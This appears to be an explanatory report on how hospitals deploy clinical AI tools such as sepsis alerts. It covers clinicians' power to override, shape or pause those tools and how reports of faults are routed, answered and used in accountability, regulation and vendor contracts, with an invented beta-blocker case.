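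Participants in the same study also wanted rigorous evidence about the AI before they would trust it, but agreed that even good evidence would not replace their judgement about an individual patient. Many clinicians may therefore already see the value of calibrated trust and mostly lack the information to achieve it.

Some distrust is justified and will outlast the tool that caused it. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Later evaluations found the model to be much less accurate than advertised. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the model, and that it has since released a version that performs better. Nurses who remember the first version may need more than friendly meetings to believe that the new one is better. Epic could start by giving them the new version's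 false-alert rate on their own wards.

### Overriding, shaping and refusing a tool

Respecting clinicians' agency can mean letting them override an output for one patient, shape how the tool works, or refuse to have it on their ward. A hospital can grant one of these powers and withhold the others. At the Singapore clinic where the chest X-ray tool was introduced largely from the top down, for example, doctors could disagree with any result but had little say in whether to adopt the tool.

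Most tools only advise, so clinicians can override them on paper, but they may find it hard in practice. After a sepsis alert triggered a protocol, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient. Officially, staff's judgement came first, but Hart had to defy a colleague to use his own. A less experienced nurse, or one with no physician within earshot, might have given the fluids.

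A hospital that wants to let nurses override an alert should therefore write the exception into the protocol. For sepsis, the protocol could require a nurse who sees a reason to withhold fluids to pause and call a physician, and forbid anyone from ordering the nurse to continue in the meantime. Hart's refusal would have followed such a protocol.

Clinicians who are free to reject a tool's conclusion may also still have to do the work it creates. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. The hospital requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams, which can be true even though nurses cannot skip an alert they think is not worth checking.

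At Duke, the physician had the final say, and nurses accepted this. One nurse said of the physicians, "They're the ones that know the patient." But some physicians did not feel entirely free to decide. At first, some worried they could be sued if they chose not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. One imagined the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me", but thought the extra vigilance was partly a good thing.

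Shaping a tool is a bigger power, and people can do much of it without anyone recognising that they are shaping the tool. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for Data & Society, an American research institute. They found that the tool disrupted working relationships in the hospital and that the rapid response nurses did most of the work of mending them. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and say it is often hidden and undervalued.

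The disruption came partly from the hierarchy. Royer (2020) explains in a summary of the report *Repairing Innovation* that nurses now had to phone physicians about a possible diagnosis in patients they had never seen. The nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules and gauged physicians' mood by asking how they were. Sandhu and colleagues report that nurses also grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Nobody had designed these methods, but the tool depended on them, because a physician who stopped answering the phone would never have learned of an alert.

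Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls, rather than the alerts, improved patients' care by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. If so, a hospital that bought the same software but had no nurses making these calls would benefit much less from it.

Although the work was partly a burden, nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they were proud of the new role, and one preferred it to turning patients and "putting out fires on the unit". But nurses can be proud of a role and still be underpaid or overlooked. A hospital could recognise the work by scheduling time for it, including it in job descriptions and counting it in the cost of the tool.

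The savings from AI can look larger than they are if nobody counts the time clinicians spend checking its work. Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure, and the head of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. It is unclear from the published figure whether anyone subtracted the time spent checking.

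Clinicians are least likely to have the power to refuse a tool altogether. Hart refused one instruction, but he could not have removed the alert. At UC Davis Health, Melissa Beebe's union contract entitled her to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton. Nurses' questions reached managers this way, but the contract did not require the managers to have good answers or to delay BioButton until they did.

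A hospital could give ward staff a collective right to pause a tool. If, say, a third of the nurses on a ward reported a safety concern, the hospital could suspend the tool there until someone independent of the project had looked into it. This is easier to defend than letting any one clinician switch the tool off for the whole ward, which would be unwise because patients could lose a useful warning over one person's dislike of it. Duke's fact sheet came close to a right to pause, but it did not give staff the power to stop the tool.

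Without such a right, nurses have to seek influence in other ways. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told a city council committee that some of the largest private hospital systems were spending heavily on AI while their wards were short of staff. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. AI was only one of their grievances, but staff who have no say over their hospital's AI tools are likely to raise the subject in bargaining.

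### When consultation is a way to win compliance

Mona Sloane and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving anyone real influence over it. In a hospital, managers might sign the contract and then hold workshops about the colour of an alert. Staff would feel consulted, and some would defend the tool to colleagues, even though nobody had asked whether the ward needed it.

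The experiments make this objection stronger. Smith-Renner's participants trusted weak software more because they could give feedback, even though nobody had yet used it. Dietvorst's participants were almost as willing to use a model they could barely adjust as one they could adjust five times as much. A manager who cared only about adoption could reasonably conclude that a feedback button and one minor setting would be enough.

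Many people may not notice when an organisation ignores their feedback, so their trust in it may not fall. In Honeycutt's experiments, people who believed that the system was learning from them tended to agree that it used their feedback correctly, even though it used none of it. Clinicians who send in a general comment and later see a new version cannot easily tell whether the two are connected. Some people surely will notice and lose trust, as the older psychology experiments suggest, especially if they reported a specific fault and keep seeing it.

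Offering people limited control can be honest. Dietvorst's participants knew exactly how far they could adjust the model, and they earned more by using it. A hospital can likewise tell staff that it has already bought a tool and will keep the vendor's model, but that they can decide who gets the alerts and when. This doesn't mislead nurses, though they may resent having had no part in the bigger decision.

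Consultation can also make a tool less intrusive, which a campaign for compliance would be unlikely to do. After Sandhu's interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to phone physicians who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. The physicians had complained about pointless interruptions, and the change led to fewer calls. This is fairly good evidence that the team was listening, although the team still decided which complaints to act on.

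Clinicians' influence is more secure when it comes with a position or a contract, because managers cannot quietly stop consulting people who have a right to take part. The objection that Stanford's data-science team had no nurses carried weight because it came from the chief nursing officer. A staff nurse with the same opinion might have had only a survey in which to express it. Beebe's contract gave her a formal route to the hospital's leaders, whether or not they welcomed her questions. Neither arrangement guarantees a good decision, and a nurse on a committee can be outvoted or come to identify with the project.

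People can check whether a hospital's consultation is real by asking which decisions were still open when staff were first consulted, and by asking for an example of a tool that the hospital dropped, delayed or restricted because of what staff said. If a hospital has introduced twenty tools and has no such example, either it chose the tools extremely well or it was never willing to let staff objections change its plans.

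## Judging whether the exchange makes anyone accountable

A hospital can welcome reports and improve the tool without anyone having to answer for a fault. A reviewer can check whether a hospital has accountability in Bovens's sense by following a single report through the system to see who has to explain what happened, and to whom.

### Five questions to ask

| Question | A good answer | A bad sign |
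|---|---|---|
| Who must answer the report? | A named person at the hospital and another at the developer | "The AI team", or a shared inbox |
| By when? | A number of days, in the contract or in hospital policy | "As soon as possible" |
| On what record? | The report, the tool's version, its output and the data it used, all within the hospital's reach | Only the developer has the logs |
| Who can judge the answer? | People who did not build, buy or promote the tool | The project team reviews itself |
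| Who can pause or withdraw the tool? | A named role that staff can reach at night, with a plan for working without the tool | Nobody is sure, or only the vendor can |

Policies tend to look better than practice, so the reviewer should pick three old reports at random and ask to see the replies. The reviewer could also ask a nurse on a Sunday night how to get the tool paused.

Independent judges are hardest to find for tools built in-house, because everyone involved has the same employer. The quality department or a senior clinician from another specialty would be a better judge than the innovation team's own steering group.

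The bluntest consequence a hospital can impose is to pause the tool. It can also restrict the tool to certain patients, withhold a payment or decline to renew the contract. These threats are weaker when the tool comes with the electronic health record, as it does at most American hospitals that use predictive AI, because replacing the record system is expensive.

### One complaint at two hospitals

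In an invented example, a tool scores ward patients for their risk of sudden deterioration. On 3 March a nurse finds a patient pale and confused, with falling blood pressure. The tool had rated her low-risk all morning. The nurse suspects the score stayed low because the patient takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart, so her pulse never rose as it would in most people that ill. The patient goes to intensive care and recovers, and the nurse reports the miss.

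At the first hospital, a button in the tool sends the report to the vendor's support desk. The nurse gets an automatic thank-you message. A product manager adds the report to a list of possible improvements, without a date, and the hospital gets no copy. The contract requires the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to fix faults but lets the vendor decide what a fault is.

In June the tool misses another patient on a beta blocker, who dies. The hospital's investigators don't know about the report from March. They work from the ward's charts and find that a nurse took one set of observations 40 minutes late. According to the training slides, clinicians remain responsible for monitoring their patients, so the investigators recommend retraining the nurse.

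At the second hospital, the same report goes into the ordinary safety-reporting system with a box ticked for AI, and the vendor gets a copy. The hospital's named owner for the tool has two working days to respond, and she warns the wards not to rely on low scores in patients on beta blockers. The contract gives the vendor 14 days to say in writing whether it tested the tool on such patients and whether other customers have reported the same problem. The vendor admits that it never tested the tool on these patients and that it has had nine similar reports since the autumn.

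Meanwhile, the hospital checks its records for the past six months:

| Patients who deteriorated | Flagged beforehand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On a beta blocker | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Not on a beta blocker | 36 of 45 | 80% |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. A panel with no members from the project reads the vendor's answer and finds it inadequate because the vendor could have warned its customers months earlier. The panel hides the tool's score for patients on beta blockers, withholds part of the fee until the vendor fixes the fault, and sends the nurse its decision.

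The vendor may take as long to fix the model at the second hospital as at the first, but at the second it has to explain the delay, and the wards have a warning in the meantime. The panel could reach a firm conclusion only because the hospital had records of patients who got no alert. Without those records, the panel would have had only one nurse's theory and the vendor's opinion of it.

The full procedure takes many hours, so it makes sense to reserve it for harm, near misses and patterns that several people report.

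### How common such arrangements are

There seems to be no good count of how many hospitals could answer all five questions. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

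Yesil does not name the review behind this figure, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. His conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch also goes further than the figure supports, because a study can fail to mention a mechanism that exists. This is particularly likely if the study is about development or the first few weeks of use. The sample is small too, and even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no such mechanism in them would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having one. Duke's Sepsis Watch had one during its pilot, when hospital leaders, including clinicians, met every month to review it.

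*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of other reviews, concludes that hospitals govern AI tools after launch, but unevenly, and that there is little mature evidence from routine care. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), another review, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

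People who run these programmes describe similar problems. Joyce, Economou and Silcox drew on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators for *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026). They report that clear accountability for each individual tool is "often lacking in practice". *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a checklist for new AI projects that an NHS trust in England wrote after finding recurring gaps in its own projects, including in governance, procurement and monitoring.

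People who write frameworks and checklists have some incentive to find gaps, but these accounts fit the survey in which most American hospitals using predictive AI named several internal bodies as accountable for evaluating it. The typical hospital probably already has a committee and is more likely to lack a named person, a deadline or any leverage over the vendor.

### Legal duties and official guidance

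Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the lack of clear responsibility for clinical AI an "accountability vacuum", though she does not mean that there is no law. She distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction is useful because the four do not apply equally to everyone. For example, a doctor or nurse can lose a licence to practise, but the engineer who chose the training data faces no equivalent penalty.

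Several rules could force a developer or hospital to respond to a report. This was their status in December 2026 for AI in medical devices:

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The hospital monitors the tool, reports risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and suspends a tool that it has reason to think presents a risk | Starts in August 2028 |
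| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use | Probably no effect before August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Probably no effect before August 2028, and narrow for medical devices |
| EU medical-device law | The manufacturer reports serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient dies | In force |
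| US device-reporting rules | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days; the hospital reports deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | In force |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The hospital monitors its tools and shares safety events confidentially | Voluntary |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | The developer and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards | In force, though NHS England has been reviewing them |

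Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Union has delayed the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Article 26 is among the delayed obligations. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* sets out that most of the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk is in the postponed part. They therefore probably do not yet bind the makers of medical AI, though a hospital with a serious case should ask a lawyer.

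Article 73 will do little for an injured patient even in 2028, because for AI in medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Physical harm stays under medical-device law, which already requires manufacturers to report it.

Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully sold a model of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling it without the new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design triggers all of them, so a developer who redesigns a tool because of clinicians' complaints could face more regulation than one who ignores them. The rules may change again before the start date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

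Existing American device-reporting rules apply only to tools that count as devices. Sepsis Watch does not, because Duke set it up as decision support, and Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation tools are also outside the FDA's authority. The rules are also better suited to machines that break down than to models that make estimates. If a maker expects its tool to miss 20% of deteriorating patients, one missed patient is not obviously a malfunction. In the invented case, the hospital would have to decide whether the low score may have contributed to a serious injury. If it decided that the patient would have needed intensive care anyway, it would have no duty to report.

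The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with CHAI in 2025. The guidance defines safety events more broadly, including unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses, so the nurse's report from March would clearly qualify. But hospitals share these events anonymously, so although sharing them is a good way to warn other hospitals about beta blockers, it does little to hold a particular vendor accountable.

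England's standards come closest to answering the five questions. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. The maker and the organisation must each name a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and write a safety case before the system goes live. A nurse's complaint about beta blockers would belong in the hazard log, where someone has to assess the risk and record what was done about it. The standards are weakest on independence, because each safety officer works for the organisation whose system they sign off. They also set no deadline for replying to the nurse.

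### Joint audits and Duke's safety reviews

In a medical algorithmic audit, clinicians and developers look for an AI tool's failures together, without waiting for a complaint. They agree on what the tool is for, map how staff use it, list the ways it could fail and how much harm each would do, and then test it on different groups of patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, staff can use the results to make the tool safer or to withdraw it.

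Some of the audit's designers tried it on a model that detected hip fractures at least as well as radiologists did. They found that the model made more mistakes in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. This fault is similar in kind to the beta blocker one, and the audit exposed it before the model reached patients.

Developers and clinicians have good reason to audit the tool together, since developers know what was in the training data and clinicians know which mistakes are dangerous. But a developer who helps decide what counts as a failure is partly judging its own work. The hospital can avoid this by letting both sides investigate and leaving the verdict to people who took no part in the audit.

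Joyce and colleagues describe the permanent system Duke now has for investigating problems with AI. Each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff report problems through the same system as any other safety event, and a flag marks those that may involve AI. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the usual investigation. Even if nobody was hurt, the reviewer records the severity, the cause and what the owners will do in response. Complaints about usability or fairness go into a separate database.

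The paper also recommends that, where possible, different people oversee and deploy a tool. This would be a clear improvement on Sepsis Watch, whose governance committee had promoting the tool among its goals. Hospitals should also plan how staff will work if a tool has to be switched off. When a tool's owner changes jobs, they should name a new one, which is easy to forget, because reports sent to the previous owner are unlikely to get an answer.

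Patients are mostly missing from this system. They and their families are often the first to notice harm, but they cannot report a tool they do not know about. Duke's flag helps a little, because a patient-relations officer who hears a complaint can tick the box for them.

Duke's system is weaker on deadlines and vendors. Serious events go to the AI governance leadership "in a timely fashion", with no set number of days. The paper calls for vendors to disclose updates and help with investigations, but does not specify what a hospital should do if they refuse. It also does not state how many reports Duke has received or how many tools it has paused. One of its authors works in the programme that runs the system.

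### Whether reports move blame onto clinicians

Warnings and feedback buttons might mainly make it easier to blame clinicians. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators got much of the blame although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

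A fact sheet could have the same effect. Suppose the vendor of the invented tool adds a warning that it "may underestimate risk in patients taking beta blockers". The vendor has disclosed the fault, and a nurse who trusts a low score for one of them has ignored the warning. But that nurse may be caring for eight patients and using several tools, each with its own list of exceptions. Hiding the score for patients on beta blockers would protect them much better than the warning.

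Logs of overrides can also make good clinicians look careless. Take 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are right:

| | Right alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses act on them | 190 | 10 |
| Nurses dismiss them | 10 | 790 |

The nurses dismissed 800 alerts and were right about 790 of them, or 99%. But if the hospital reviews overrides only after a patient is harmed, it will see the other ten, and every override it sees will look like a mistake. An investigator who reviews one of the ten should also see how often that nurse was right to dismiss an alert.

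An administrator at an English NHS trust told Nouis and colleagues that the trust records whether staff follow or override each AI recommendation, and that consistent errors lead it to "investigate both the algorithm and user behavior". That is reasonable if the trust examines both equally closely. But staff were concerned that the AI's logs were not part of the trust's process for serious incidents. If so, the trust could use the logs to study its staff, while people investigating a patient's death might never see what the tool had advised.

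Most people in the study thought clinicians should be primarily responsible for patients' outcomes, but some were unsure where that responsibility ended. One doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. A developer wondered whether giving a patient the wrong priority would count as a user error or a fault in the algorithm, and wanted an agreed procedure for such cases, but nobody in the study seems to have had one.

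The American Medical Association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its members would benefit from this, but the argument is still sound because a doctor cannot inspect the training data. A Lancet article, with extracts in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and proposes shifting liability to the organisations that design and deploy such tools. It cites studies in which clinicians often deferred to a tool even when other information contradicted it.

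There is also a strong argument that reports protect clinicians. In the invented case, the nine earlier reports prove that the vendor knew about beta blockers before March. Without them, it could say in June that nobody had told it. Courts in many countries consider what a company knew, or should have known, when deciding whether it ought to have warned its customers. The nurse's report also shows that she raised the problem three months before the death. Even a fact sheet can help, because a clinician who used the tool exactly as instructed has a good defence.

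Whether a report protects the nurse or the vendor depends largely on who has a copy. At the first hospital, only the vendor had the report from March, so the investigators could examine only the nurses' work. A feedback button that sends reports only to the vendor may therefore be worse for clinicians than an ordinary incident form. Hospitals can fix this cheaply by sending each reporter a copy and requiring investigators to ask, in every case, what the tool showed and whether anyone had reported the problem before.

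### Contracts and the fear of being sued

A report that proves the developer knew about a fault can also prove that the hospital knew and kept using the tool. Both therefore have a reason to limit what is recorded. A manager might ask staff to phone instead of writing, or change "the tool missed a dying patient" to "score discrepancy noted". A developer might decide not to ask for feedback, because it is harder to prove that the company knew about a fault if nobody had a way to report it.

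In some places, the law gives companies less reason to avoid learning about problems with their products. Device makers in the United States and the EU must record and investigate complaints, and Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to actively look for problems. A new EU directive on product liability also treats software as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective, so a missing complaint log could harm the company's case more than a log that shows problems.

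Another approach is to protect the people who report. In the United States, a hospital's official report about a device generally cannot be used against anyone in a private lawsuit, unless whoever made it knew it was false. A separate 2005 law protects material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse such reports. An ordinary email to a vendor usually has neither protection. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further safe harbours, so hospitals can share what they learn about AI without fear of being sued.

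Keeping reports out of court would probably lead to more of them, but an injured patient may need them to show that the developer knew of the fault. A sensible compromise would protect staff's opinions about what went wrong but let courts see the facts, including the tool's version, what it showed, who reported the problem and when the developer heard about it. Staff could then speculate freely about causes, but the hospital and the developer could not hide when they learned of the problem.

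Hospitals can settle much of this in the contract. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends using procurement to divide the monitoring between provider and hospital, and includes how often physicians override the tool among the things to monitor. A hospital should also ask for:

- its own copy of every report and log, which it can keep after the contract ends
- a written answer to serious reports within a fixed number of days
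- notice of similar reports from other customers, without their names
- notice of any new version that could affect safety
- the right to pause the tool without paying for the time it is off

The hospital should refuse any clause that makes it or its clinicians responsible for faults in the model. A vendor may accept these terms from a large hospital system but not from a small one. Small hospitals can improve their chances by buying together. If a hospital can get only one of these terms, it should choose its own copy of the reports and logs, because without them it may not be able to show that it told the vendor about a problem.
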